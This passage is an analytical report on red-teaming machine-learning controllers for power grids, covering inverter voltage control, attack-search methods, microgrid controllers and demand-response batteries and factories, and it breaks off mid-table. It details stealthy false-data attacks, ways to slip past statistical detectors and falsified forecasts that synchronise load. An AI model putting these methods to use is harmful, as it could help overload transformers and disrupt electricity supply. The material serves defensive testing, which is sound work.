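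Owners and manufacturers can update many of these devices remotely, and Berkeley Lab expects an attacker to use that access. Checking each device separately may find nothing wrong, because every new setting can be reasonable on its own. A red team's attack budget therefore needs both a limit per device and a limit on the attacker's share of the network's total inverter capacity. Batteries add to the problem because they can draw or supply power whether or not the sun is shining.

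Defenders can use the same remote access. An earlier Berkeley Lab project, CIGAR, trained controllers to counter attacks on solar inverters by adjusting the inverters the attacker had not compromised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) tested such a controller on a simulated 37-bus network where the attack made the voltage oscillate. In the morning, the remaining inverters had enough spare capacity to damp the oscillation, but at midday the controller had to reduce solar output first.

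The reason is that an inverter has a fixed total capacity *S* for real power *P*, which does useful work, and reactive power *Q*, which the controller uses to correct the voltage:

*Q*_max = √(*S*² − *P*²)

An inverter with a capacity of 10 kVA can provide 6 kvar of reactive power while supplying 8 kW of real power, but none while supplying 10 kW. The defence therefore has the least reactive power available on sunny days, when solar output is high.

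### The designers' own experiments

SPADES added batteries to both the attack and the defence, and its main experiments dealt with voltage imbalance. Distribution networks carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a small customer often connects to only one. If one phase has much more load or generation than the others, its voltage diverges from theirs. This imbalance can overheat three-phase motors and burn out their windings.

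Berkeley Lab modelled an island that loses its only link to the mainland during a hurricane and has to rely on batteries and a diesel generator. The attacker switched off all the distributed batteries on one phase. The controller visibly reduced the resulting imbalance between phases by using the spare capacity of battery inverters to supply reactive power on one phase and absorb it on another. In a second experiment, the same attack happened while the batteries were reducing a peak in demand. The controller lowered both the average and the worst imbalance by about one percentage point, and the batteries reduced the peak by almost the same amount as they did without the controller.

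The unchanged peak reduction follows largely from the design. The controller may use only the capacity that a battery is not already using for real power, so in a simulation it cannot interfere with the battery's main function. The voltage improvement is real, but it was measured against batteries that supplied no reactive power. A fixed rule without machine learning might have achieved some of it.

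Real equipment also played a smaller part than the term "hardware-in-the-loop" suggests. Solar panels provided the generation data, and measurements from home batteries set the limit on reactive power. But the batteries could not supply reactive power on command, so Berkeley Lab simulated that function on a standard 37-node test network. The equipment supplied data to the simulation but received no commands from the controller.

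The experiments therefore leave out delays in the inverter's response to commands, commands it carries out only partly, and conflicts with its built-in controls. Delay matters most, because a late correction can make a voltage swing worse. Berkeley Lab expects future batteries to have the missing function, and the obvious next step would be to repeat the test on them.

In simulation, the controller was effective with up to about 40% of inverter capacity compromised, provided the attack was spread fairly evenly over the network. Above that, the remaining devices did not have enough capacity to offset the attack completely. The 40% figure can't serve as a safety threshold for a real network, because the result depended heavily on the network's layout and on which devices were compromised. It is still useful for judging excess loss, because a failure well below that limit is more likely to come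 from the policy than from a lack of capacity.

### How the red team measured harm

Berkeley Lab lists disconnected load, voltage oscillation and voltage imbalance among the harms that Siemens's attack search tried to maximise. Siemens's own report of November 2022, which Berkeley Lab reprints in an appendix, describes a narrower search:

| Harm measure | What it records | Part of the search? |
|---|---|---|
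| Disconnected load | How many loads lose power, and for how long | No, because it would have required a detailed model of protection equipment |
| Oscillation | Repeated swings in voltage | No, because the simulator was weak at fast dynamics |
| Voltage imbalance | The largest gap between one phase and the average of all three | Yes |
| Substation power factor | The share of the substation's power flow that is real power | Yes, combined with imbalance |

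So the search did not target the most serious harm, which is customers losing power. A network could do well against these attacks and still be vulnerable to one that trips its protection equipment.

For each bus, Siemens calculated the imbalance from the three phase voltages *V*ₐ, *V*_b and *V*_c and their average *V*ₘ, and kept the worst bus:

imbalance = max over buses of [max(|*V*ₐ − *V*ₘ|, |*V*_b − *V*ₘ|, |*V*_c − *V*ₘ|) / *V*ₘ]

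If the phases are at 102%, 101% and 97% of nominal voltage, the average is 100% and the imbalance is 3%. An improvement of one percentage point, as in the designers' experiment, would reduce the imbalance to 2%.

The combined score was:

score = (1 − imbalance + power factor) / 2

A healthy grid scores close to 1, and the attacker tries to lower the score. Voltage imbalance and power factor have equal weight in the score but very different ranges. If imbalance enters as the plain ratio above, a rise from 2% to 5% would worry an engineer but lowers the score by only 0.015. A fall in power factor from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers it by 0.075. An attack can therefore lower the score mainly by reducing the power factor, for which a distribution utility may have to pay a penalty, while leaving the voltages almost balanced. A tester who wants to know whether the controller prevents imbalance should search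 for attacks that increase imbalance alone.

### What each step costs the attacker

Most tests in earlier sections gave the attacker a fixed power, such as changing a reading by 10%. Siemens also modelled how the attacker gets that power. Leao, Vempati and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based Identification of Most Critical Cyberattacks in Industrial Systems*, describe the method. They add a map of the communication network to the grid simulation and sort the attacker's possible actions into three categories:

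| Category | What the attacker gains | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contact with a device or communication link | Isolation and good access controls |
| Exploit | The ability to alter how the device behaves | A need for specialist knowledge or an undiscovered flaw |
| Impact | An effect on the grid | Built-in protections that the attacker must override |

Every action has a cost *φ*, an abstract measure of effort. The attacker looks for the sequence of actions that makes the grid's performance *y* as low as possible within a budget *β*:

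minimise *y*, subject to Σ*φ* ≤ *β*

Only relative costs matter, since doubling every cost and the budget changes nothing. But someone has to set them, and experts find it hard to put a number on effort. Leao and colleagues suggest borrowing the Elo system, which rates chess players. An expert compares two actions, A and B, and says which takes more effort. The method first estimates the probability that A will come out as at least as hard as B, and then updates A's cost:

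*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*φ*_B − *φ*_A)/*K*))

new *φ*_A = *φ*_A + *k*(*G* − *E*)

Here *G* is 1 if the expert finds A harder, 0.5 if the two are similar and 0 if A is easier. *K* sets the scale of the costs, and *k* sets how quickly they adjust. If A and B start with equal costs, *E* is 0.5, and A's cost rises by half of *k* when the expert finds it harder. If A already costs far more than B, the same judgment barely changes A's cost.

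By June 2023, Siemens had proposed direct formulas for two of the categories. The cost of access is the sum of four scores from 1 to 10, so it ranges from 4 to 40. The cost of an exploit is 100 × *e*^(4 − *ES*), where *ES* is a standard rating of how easily an attacker can exploit a software flaw, from 0.1 for the hardest to 4 for the easiest. This cost ranges from 100 to about 4,900. Unless Siemens rescaled these numbers before using them, even the easiest exploit has a cost two and a half times that of reaching the best-protected device, which conflicts with Leao and colleagues' requirement that costs be consistent across categories.

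The inconsistency could steer the search toward attacks on communication links, because the method adds no exploit cost when an attacker with access to a link falsifies the data on it. In the route that Siemens describes from its later tests, the attacker enters through an exposed link and falsifies the data of several devices that share it. This finding may well point to a real weakness, and an operator has good reason to protect shared links anyway. But it could also result from the assigned costs, so a red team should rerun the search with different costs and check whether the same route still ranks first.

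### How tree search finds an attack

Even a small network allows far more sequences of actions than anyone could simulate. Leao and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped the program AlphaGo defeat a professional Go player. The tree starts with no attack, and each branch is an action the attacker could take next. The search repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the top, follow the most promising branches to a point where some actions are still untried.
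2. Add one of those actions to the tree.
3. Continue with random actions until the budget runs out, then run the grid simulation and measure the harm.
4. Use the result to update the score of every branch on that path.

A common formula for the score in the first step is:

score = average harm + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is how often the search has tried this branch, *N* is how often it has reached the point where the branch starts, and *c* sets how much weight the score gives to little-tried branches. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the search has tried one entry point 20 times, with an average harm of 0.30, and another 5 times, with an average of 0.25. The scores are 0.38 and 0.41, so the search tries the second one next, because five attempts are too few to dismiss it despite its lower average.

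The method needs a lot of computation because every attempt requires a grid simulation. In an early test on a network with only three buses, Siemens needed more than seven hours to produce a 16-step attack.

To evaluate the tree search, Siemens generated 504,217 random attacks under the same budget on a larger network, a modified 123-bus test case with a second, mirrored feeder. This took 504 hours on a 32-core machine. The attacks from the tree search did more harm than at least 93% of the random ones in every run, and more than 95% in all but one run. Siemens calls these results promising.

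The tree search found attacks at about the 95th percentile of random attacks, which is less impressive than it sounds because the worst of 20 random attacks will, on average, rank about as high. The search also runs many simulations to find one attack, so it should be compared with the worst random attack from the same number of simulations. Giving the search more attempts did not produce consistently better attacks within the range Siemens tried. The search is useful for generating varied test cases, but it doesn't establish the worst case.

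### What the red team found

Berkeley Lab reports that the red team found attacks that the controller was ineffective against, and concludes more generally that the controller performs worse outside its training set. In the one example it publishes, the attack keeps changing the settings of the compromised devices. The imbalance grows, and the controller fails to contain it.

This result is more useful than the designers' own success because it shows the limits of that success, but it is imprecise. Berkeley Lab reports neither a failure rate nor how far an attack had to differ from the training cases. Siemens's reports describe the search method and its results on the network but give no figures for runs against the trained controller.

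Berkeley Lab offers two interpretations of the result. One is that the controller should work if it is trained separately for each network, on a model of that network. The other is that the training method does not produce policies that carry over to new networks, so researchers should improve the method until a single controller works on many networks.

Training a controller for each network is more practical in the short term, but it takes computing power that small utilities rarely have. NRECA, the association of US rural electric cooperatives, built the controller into a simulation tool for its members. In June 2023, the practical way for a member to get a controller for its own network was to send the network's details to Berkeley Lab, which would do the training on its own computers, but the project was about to end. Networks also change, for example when a utility moves a group of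 customers to another feeder during repairs, which leaves the controller running on a network it wasn't trained on.

A controller that generalises across networks would avoid this. Testers can check whether a controller does so by training it on some networks and testing it on others. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) proposes a defence for groups of small devices that is meant to work whatever the network's layout.

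Neither reading quite fits the published example, where the difficulty was an attack that kept changing. A controller trained on exactly the right network could still fail against it. Elsewhere, Berkeley Lab suggests that researchers widen the range of attacks in training or switch between control policies as conditions change. Testing the controller against a fixed attack and a changing one, each on the training network and on a new network, would separate the effect of the changing attack from that of the unfamiliar network. If the controller failed only on the new network, training it for each network would be enough, but that would not fix a failure against the changing attack on the training network.

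### How independent the red team was

Siemens's report of December 2021 describes contact with other project partners, although Berkeley Lab introduces the red team's reports by saying that Siemens "did not interact with the rest of the SPADES project team during the project". According to the Siemens report, Siemens discussed its attack prototypes with Berkeley Lab and shared all the attacks it considered with project partners, including Berkeley Lab and NRECA, who confirmed that the attacks were reasonable. Siemens also expected Berkeley Lab to build the final version of the attack software. The partners agreed to leave out attacks that cut off part of the network, and their discussions influenced the choice of harm measures.

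There were also ties outside the tests. *Cybersecurity via Inverter Grid Automatic Reconfiguration (CIGAR)* (Peisert, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) lists Siemens as a partner in the earlier project that SPADES built on. Daniel Arnold, Berkeley Lab's technical contact for SPADES, also co-wrote Leao and colleagues' paper on the attack search.

The statement may mean only that Siemens ran the final tests and wrote its reports alone. As written, it contradicts Siemens's account, and the more detailed of the two is probably more reliable.

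Some of this contact was useful, because a red team that doesn't understand the simulator will report faults that don't exist, and a utility association can say which attacks are realistic. But designers who know the list of attacks can prepare for exactly those, or argue that the awkward ones are out of scope, which would usually make a controller look better than it is. Siemens found failures anyway, so the doubts about independence hardly weaken that finding, though they would matter much more if the controller had passed.

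Later projects could keep the benefits of collaboration while avoiding most of the risk. The designers could help check the simulator and agree on the attack budget, while the red team withholds the final set of attacks and networks from them until the controller's parameters are fixed. The published report should list who discussed what with whom, and which attacks the partners ruled out.

### Learned attacks on frequency control

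In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at NREL, a US national laboratory since renamed NLR, tested whether a learned attacker could find harmful changes to inverter settings without a list of known attacks. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which an attacker exploited a fault in its simulator. Each inverter helps keep the grid's frequency steady by automatically changing its power in proportion to the frequency deviation it measures. This is a conventional rule, so the study tests the attack method and not an AI controller.

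The simulated grid had 10 buses, each with an inverter. A run lasted five seconds, divided into 500 steps, and always began with the same disturbance. At each step, the attacker saw the state of the whole grid and could alter how one inverter responded, with three options for each inverter. Its reward measured how much further the frequencies strayed than they would have without an attack.

The researchers also tried the 30 simplest attacks, which make the same choice at every step, and used the best of them as a baseline:

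| Attack | Reward |
|---|---|
| Best constant attack | 584 |
| Learned attack, run 1 | 584 |
| Learned attack, run 2 | 590 |
| Learned attack, run 3 | 1,085 |

The simulator fault occurred in run 3. The frequencies jumped suddenly, so it is unclear how much of that run's high result of 1,085 reflects anything a real grid would do. Run 1 rediscovered the best constant attack, and run 2 improved on it by 1%. Training took 7.2 million simulated steps, while trying the 30 constant attacks takes 15,000.

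The simple list already showed that the harm depends strongly on which inverter the attacker picks, so a defender could have decided which devices to protect first without training an attacker. It makes sense to test the simple attacks first, as it does with single line losses.

### Several learned controllers in one microgrid

Shereen, Kazari and Dán, at KTH in Stockholm, attacked a group of learned controllers in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*. Their simulated microgrid, a small grid running on its own, has four generators connected through inverters. Each generator has its own controller, which reads the local voltage and frequency and sets a target voltage. The reward is highest when the voltage stays close to nominal.

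They trained one set of controllers with the PPO algorithm and another with A2C, for 25,000 runs of 1.2 seconds each. They compared these with two model-based controllers. One shares measurements between neighbouring generators, and the other is a more cautious version that, in this microgrid, uses only local measurements.

The attacker could falsify the readings of all four generators, by up to 10% for voltage and 1% for frequency. It knew the microgrid's layout and electrical properties, and it learned by reinforcement learning over 20,000 runs. Shereen and colleagues then used every attacker against every controller. The table gives the largest voltage deviation, averaged over 50 runs, as a percentage of nominal voltage:

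| Attacker trained against | Attacking model-based, shared | Attacking model-based, local | Attacking PPO | Attacking A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, shared | 16.6% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Model-based, local | 16.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| PPO | 14.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| A2C | 14.4% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

The learned controllers held the voltage better against every attacker. Even random false readings did more damage to the model-based controller with shared measurements than the learned attacks did to the learned controllers. Yize Chen and colleagues found the reverse in 2021, when false readings hurt learned controllers much more than they hurt a conventional optimiser. Whether learned controllers are more fragile therefore depends on the particular controllers being compared. Reliance on local readings explains only part of the difference here, because the local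 model-based controller also did much worse than the learned ones.

The PPO column shows the same pattern as Pan and colleagues' line attacks, in which an attacker trained on a different controller can do more harm than one trained on the target. Against the PPO controllers, the attacker trained on them moved the voltage by 4.8%, just inside the permitted band of ±5%, while the attacker trained on the model-based controller moved it by 6.6%. A red team that trained its attacker only on the system under test, as seems natural, would have passed a controller that let another attacker push the voltage out of the band.

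Shereen and colleagues think the learned controllers react less smoothly and more randomly, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from them. If so, some of the controllers' apparent robustness may result from the attacker's failure to train well, and 6.6% may not be the worst case either.

In nearly every case, attacking two generators did almost as much harm as attacking all four. Limiting an attacker to half of the devices may therefore be a much weaker restriction than it seems. The study varied the demand but used the same four-generator network for training and testing. Shereen and colleagues leave other layouts to future work, which matters because the SPADES controller ran into trouble on new networks.

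### What MAGIC has published so far

Berkeley Lab also leads a successor to SPADES called MAGIC. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Mitigation via Analytics for Inverter-Grid Cybersecurity (MAGIC)*, its aims include detecting attacks, extending the SPADES training method to a wide range of operating conditions, and building software to test the security of the resulting AI. The second aim responds to the call for better generalisation. An NRECA fact sheet (2023) adds that the algorithms should resist poisoned training data as well as false inputs, and that the partners will test them on a commercial Siemens system for managing microgrids.

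NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* says that by February 2026 NLR and Cornell Tech were developing a structured framework for red-teaming the project's AI models, with hardware-in-the-loop tests to follow in a second phase. NRECA's *Tech Insights Project MAGIC* describes experiments on simulated utility networks and says the project runs through 2026. Both describe plans and work in progress and include no measured results. The paper by Leao and colleagues, which MAGIC helped to fund, is more substantial, but it covers the search for attacks and not the new defences.

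The 2023 fact sheet promises an independent red team, and NLR has taken over the attacking role from Siemens. But NLR plans to work with the AI's developers on the red-teaming, and Cornell is on both sides. It is helping NLR build the red-teaming framework, and NRECA names Cornell's algorithms among those that defend against NLR's attacks.

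## Demand response: tests of controllers that shift electricity use

A battery can also save its owner money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. A demand-response controller decides when to do each, and makes similar decisions about heating, car charging and factory production. An attacker who misleads many such controllers at once could cause the synchronised switching mentioned earlier.

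### How a controller picks the hour

In CityLearn, a simulator for training controllers of buildings with batteries and solar panels, each step lasts an hour. The controller reads the weather, the electricity price, the building's demand and solar output, and the battery's charge. It also receives predictions of weather and price for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. It then chooses how much of the battery's capacity to charge or discharge. An action of 0.25 fills a quarter of the battery over the next hour, and −0.10 drains a tenth. The default reward is:

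reward = min(−*E*, 0)

Here *E* is the electricity the building takes from the grid in that hour, after its own solar and battery output. The controller loses reward for every unit the building draws and gains nothing when the building exports.

Factories can split the job between a learned forecast and a conventional optimiser. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, model this arrangement. A neural network predicts the next day's hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. The optimiser then sets the factory's power use *pₜ* in each hour to minimise the predicted bill:

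minimise Σ *P̂ₜ* *pₜ*

*P̂ₜ* is the predicted price. The factory must meet its daily production target and stay within its storage and operating limits. It pays the true price, so a false forecast can shift production to expensive hours without breaking any of those limits.

### Many owners, shared data

Demand response relies on equipment in private buildings, where the grid operator can't inspect or protect it. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) points out that owners who maintain these systems may lack a utility's resources for security. Attackers have already exploited flaws in smart energy devices to build botnets (networks of hijacked devices).

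Outside companies add another weak point, because many customers or utilities may use the same cloud service. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who can't see inside a load-forecasting model but can query the service and alter some of the external data it uses. Operators then use the forecast to plan which customers to reconnect after an outage, and the plan can fail when the actual load is different.

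A test can cover three attack models:

| What the attacker changes | What happens to demand |
|---|---|
| Prices or forecasts | Controllers move demand to the wrong hours, possibly at many sites that share the data |
| Building data, such as temperature or battery charge | The controller of that building makes a bad choice |
| The devices themselves | The intruder switches loads directly, bypassing the controller |

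A load-altering attack is any attack that harms the grid by changing how much electricity customers use. An attacker can switch devices directly or deceive the controllers. Deception makes the cause harder to find because every device still works as designed. As with inverters, the attack budget has to limit the number of customers the attacker can reach as well as the size of each change.

### A neighbourhood peak that no single house reveals

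A higher bill for one customer and an overloaded network are different harms, and either can occur without the other. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 100 houses share a transformer with a limit of 300 kW. Each house uses 1 kW overnight and charges its battery at 4 kW for one hour between midnight and 4 a.m. The controllers normally stagger the charging so that 25 batteries charge in each hour, which brings overnight demand to 200 kW. Demand peaks at 250 kW in the evening.

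The true price is the same all night, but an attacker now falsifies the price forecast so that the hour from 2 a.m. looks slightly cheaper than the others, and every controller picks that hour.

| Measure | Normal night | False forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by each house, midnight to 4 a.m. | 8 kWh | 8 kWh |
| Highest demand of each house | 5 kW | 5 kW |
| Change in each house's bill | – | None |
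| Highest demand of the neighbourhood | 250 kW | 500 kW |

No house does anything unusual, since each has charged at 2 a.m. on other nights. An alarm on each meter would stay silent, and a test that averaged the results for individual houses would record no harm, although the transformer is carrying far more than its limit. The two ways of scoring a peak are:

average house peak = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₜ *E*ᵢ,ₜ

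neighbourhood peak = maxₜ Σᵢ *E*ᵢ,ₜ

*E*ᵢ,ₜ is the demand of house *i* at time *t*, and *n* is the number of houses. Only the neighbourhood peak depends on whether the houses reach their peaks together. In the opposite case, an attacker makes one battery charge during an expensive evening hour, which increases that customer's bill but raises the neighbourhood peak by at most 4 kW.

A red team should therefore add up demand at every transformer and feeder that customers share, because in a regional total a fall in one neighbourhood can hide an overload in another. Repeating the test with 10%, 50% and 100% of customers receiving the false forecast would show how many customers the attack has to reach before it does damage.

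CityLearn can do part of this. It calculates the daily peak and ramping (the sum of the hour-to-hour changes in demand) from the combined demand of all buildings, and it averages energy use, cost and carbon emissions over individual buildings. But its grid has unlimited capacity, and its prices come from historical records, so they don't respond to demand. In CityLearn, the neighbourhood above would show a doubled peak but no overload. To find out what happens to the network, a tester would have to feed that demand into a power-flow simulation.

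### Attacks on one simulated house

The most detailed experiments covered here on a learned demand-response controller are in Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024). Broda-Milian attacked the controller of a single house's battery, and the paper with Dagdougui and Al-Mallah presents the main results. The experiments were limited to one house because the attack software, which was built for image classifiers, could handle only one decision at a time. They therefore can't measure the coordinated peak described above.

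One controller used the PPO algorithm and chose from 20 fixed charging levels. The other used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that can choose any level in a continuous range. The attacks were white-box and falsified the controller's readings. The scores compare the house with the same house without a battery or controller, so a value below 1 is an improvement. These are the results for PPO:

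| Attack | Electricity drawn from grid | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Any wrong action, limited budget | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Any wrong action, smallest change that works | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Worst action every hour | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The two attacks designed to cause any wrong action changed at least 99% of the controller's decisions but did little damage, because most of the new actions were close to the original ones. They made the battery charge instead of discharge, or the reverse, in only 6% to 8% of hours. The share of changed decisions would therefore overstate the attacks' success.

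For the strongest attack, Broda-Milian trained a second policy to maximise electricity use, then falsified the controller's readings so that it copied this policy. The false readings were easy to spot because temperatures were wrong by several degrees.

The tripling of electricity use is also partly due to CityLearn's scoring, which adds up the electricity drawn from the grid without subtracting the electricity sent back. If a house uses 1 kWh an hour, and its battery charges by 3 kWh in one hour and discharges by 3 kWh in the next, the house draws 4 kWh and then exports 2 kWh. Its net use over the two hours is 2 kWh, but CityLearn counts 4. The attacking policy alternated between large charges and discharges like these. The swings in demand are real, though, and they explain the huge rise in ramping.

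Broda-Milian then developed a method, the bifurcation attack, that aims only to reverse the battery's direction. If the controller wants to charge, any discharging action will do. With *z_y* as the controller's score for its original action and *G* as the set of opposite actions, the attack tries to reduce:

*z_y* − max over *i* in *G* of *zᵢ*

When this difference falls below zero, an opposite action has overtaken the original one. For SAC, which has no separate score for each action, the attack pushes the single output towards the opposite sign. The next table compares this method with an ordinary gradient attack, with both allowed to change each reading by up to 5% of its range:

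| Controller and attack | Electricity drawn | Daily peak | Ramping | Hours with direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ordinary | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| SAC, bifurcation | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| PPO, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| PPO, bifurcation | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

With the same budget, the choice of target mattered a great deal. But the 5% limit was too loose for some readings. It allowed a plausible error of 1.3 °C in temperature, but also an error of 44 kWh in solar output, more than ten times the highest value in the data. Broda-Milian traced this to a scaling fault in CityLearn and corrected for it in the later tests of hidden attacks. The figures in the table probably overstate what an attacker could do with believable readings.

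### Small changes and the tests that catch them

The hidden attack changed most readings by no more than 3% of their range, equivalent to 0.8 °C in outdoor temperature or 3% of the battery's capacity. It did not change the clock or the solar output, and it avoided impossible values such as negative sunlight. It still raised the electricity score by 0.085 when used against SAC.

Broda-Milian used a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates whether two sets of readings could come from the same source. A year of false readings passed the test. But when Broda-Milian compared the changes from one hour to the next, the test clearly separated the false readings from the true ones. The attack chose each false reading without regard to the one before, so the readings changed too much between hours. Temperature, for example, changed about 1.5 times as much per hour as normal.

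An operator could build a detector on this, but it would need many readings to work, because 97.6% of the individual hourly changes under attack were within the normal range. The experiment also had the true readings for comparison. An operator would have only past data, which differ from the present for reasons other than an attack, such as new electric cars. Overloading a transformer may take only one hour, so a detector that needs weeks of data would raise the alarm too late.

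CityLearn can't show which hours matter most because it models a grid with unlimited capacity, where no hour is critical. In Broda-Milian's tests, attacking only the half of the hours that the controller rated most valuable did no more damage than attacking a random half. A real attacker would presumably wait for a cold evening when the network was already close to its limit, so this result shouldn't reassure anyone about timed attacks.

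### Why fixed charging levels held up better

PPO resisted the attacks better than SAC, but the two differ in both their training algorithm and their choice of actions. To separate these, Broda-Milian and colleagues added a PPO controller with a continuous range of charging levels. The hidden attack raised the scores by the following amounts:

| Controller | Electricity drawn | Daily peak | Ramping |
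|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 fixed levels | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, continuous | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, continuous | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Fixed levels cut the extra electricity use by about three-quarters compared with continuous PPO, and without an attack the fixed-level controller performed about as well as SAC. Fixed levels probably limit the increase because a small false reading has no effect until another action's score overtakes the original's, while a continuous controller shifts its output a little with every change.

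The advantage did not extend to ramping, where SAC had the smallest increase. The continuous PPO controller needed 80 times as many training rounds and a different reward before it performed comparably, so its weakness may partly reflect how it was trained. Fixed levels are a simple option worth testing, but the evidence from one house doesn't justify treating them as a general defence. They also don't prevent many controllers from choosing the same level at the same time.

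A black-box test supports the finding on electricity use. The attacker recorded the controller's readings and actions, trained a model to imitate the controller, and used that model to design false readings. To eliminate the controller's energy savings, the attacker had to change readings by about 13% of their range for fixed-level PPO and 6% for SAC. Changes above 3% were statistically detectable in this setting.

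Adversarial training was less attractive. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a fixed-level PPO controller in alternating rounds with a learned attacker. The resulting controller lost less performance than the ordinary one under every attack, but it performed worse when nobody attacked. Under the weaker attacks, it still drew more electricity than the ordinary controller, although its peaks and ramping were lower. The researchers don't recommend the method for homes facing these white-box attacks but think it could suit a large storage facility. Adversarial training improved normal performance in the voltage and line-loss experiments described earlier, so an operator can't assume that it will help or hurt when there is no attack.

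The attacker's budget during training may be part of the explanation. The attacker could change temperature by 16% of its range and price by 52%. With still larger budgets, the controller learned never to use the battery, so an attack would not lower its performance, but its owner would save nothing.

### False forecasts and factory bills

Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied industrial plants instead of a house and measured only the plants' electricity costs. They trained a price-forecasting model on German market data from 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for the main test. The attacker knew the model's parameters and altered its input data.

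One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, called the mirror attack, tried to make cheap hours look expensive and expensive hours look cheap. For each hour, it pushed the forecast towards this target:

target price = *μ* − 3(*P̂ₜ* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the day's average predicted price. If the average is €80 per MWh, an hour priced at €60 gets a target of €140, and an hour priced at €100 gets a target of €20.

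The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. Suppose electricity costs €75 in one hour and €85 in another. If the forecast is €40 too low for both, the factory still picks the cheaper hour. If the forecast swaps the two prices, each is wrong by only €10, but the factory shifts production to the more expensive hour. A red team that ranked the attacks by forecast error would have wrongly rated the first as more harmful.

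Kortmann and Cramer applied the mirror attack to models of four electrolysis processes. The small changes were about a tenth of a standard deviation and the large ones about half. All figures are for one month:

| Process | Saving from demand response, no attack | Cost of small changes | Cost of large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
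| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Every plant kept more than 90% of its savings under small changes, but under large changes the aluminium plant would have done better running at constant power. In a separate test on a generic flexible plant, the effect also depended on the season. Large changes reduced the savings to about zero in winter but left some in summer, when midday solar power gives prices a strong daily pattern that was hard to reverse with the attack.

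The 90% figure depends on what counts as a small change. Kortmann and Cramer set the limit by judging when a person would notice the altered data, and they did not test an automatic detector. Software might catch smaller changes than this, though a busy scheduler might miss larger ones. White-box access favoured the attacker, but the mirror rule does not account for a particular plant's limits. Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed attack could cost more.

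The result is fairly reassuring for a factory owner but provides little information about the network, because each plant in the study responds alone and pays a market price that its own demand can't change. If many plants bought the same false forecast, they could all move production into the same hours. That could raise the regional peak in demand substantially even if each plant lost little money. Testing for this would require scheduling the plants together and running their combined demand through a model of the grid.

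## From simulator to real equipment: the test facilities

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, where an attack is cheap to repeat and can't damage anything. But a simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't model, so a serious finding needs checking on something closer to a real grid. More realism means fewer runs:

| Test level | What it adds | What it still leaves out | Practical number of runs |
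|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state simulator | Line flows and voltages after each change has settled | The seconds before they settle | Up to millions |
| Dynamic simulator | Swings in frequency and voltage | Late or lost messages | Thousands |
| Co-simulation | The communication network | The devices' actual software and electronics | Hundreds to thousands |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some real devices | The rest of the grid, which stays simulated | Dozens to hundreds |
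| Full-scale test grid | Real lines, transformers and protection equipment | The size of a public grid, and its customers | Dozens |
| Supervised field trial | Real loads, staff and weather | Attacks too dangerous to try | A handful |

The last column is a rough judgement for runs that each cover about half an hour of grid operation.

### Steady-state and dynamic simulators

A steady-state simulator calculates where the power flows settle after each change, then jumps to the next step, which is five minutes later in Grid2Op. This makes it fast enough for machine learning. Zetto and colleagues' controller trained for about 40 million steps, which would take 380 years on a real grid.

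Grid2Op can miss a failure that happens between steps. After a line is lost, its calculation may find an acceptable new state that the real grid would never reach, because generators would lose synchronism in the first few seconds. A dynamic simulator models those seconds. The NREL study of frequency control used 100 steps for each second of grid time. At that rate, the five minutes that Grid2Op covers in one step would take 30,000.

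The dynamic simulator's extra detail also introduces new sources of error, such as the numerical instability in that study. A red team can search for attacks in the fast simulator, then replay the harmful ones in the dynamic simulator.

### Adding the communication network

Both kinds of simulator usually assume that measurements and commands arrive instantly. Co-simulation removes this assumption by running a grid simulator and a communications simulator together. *NATIG* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes an open-source tool that uses GridLAB-D to simulate the distribution network, NS3 to simulate the communication network and HELICS to link the two. The tool includes a library of grid models, communication models and attack scenarios.

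In a typical co-simulation, the grid simulator calculates a voltage and passes it to the communications simulator as a message. The message may arrive late, altered or not at all. The controller acts on whatever it receives, and its command travels back through the same network while the grid keeps changing.

An invented example shows why the delay matters. A controller reads the voltage once a second and tries to remove a fraction *k* of the deviation from nominal. If its readings are *d* seconds old, the deviation *v* follows:

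*v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ − *k* *v*ₜ₋_d

The voltage starts at nominal and jumps by 4% at second 0. The table shows the deviation in percent:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
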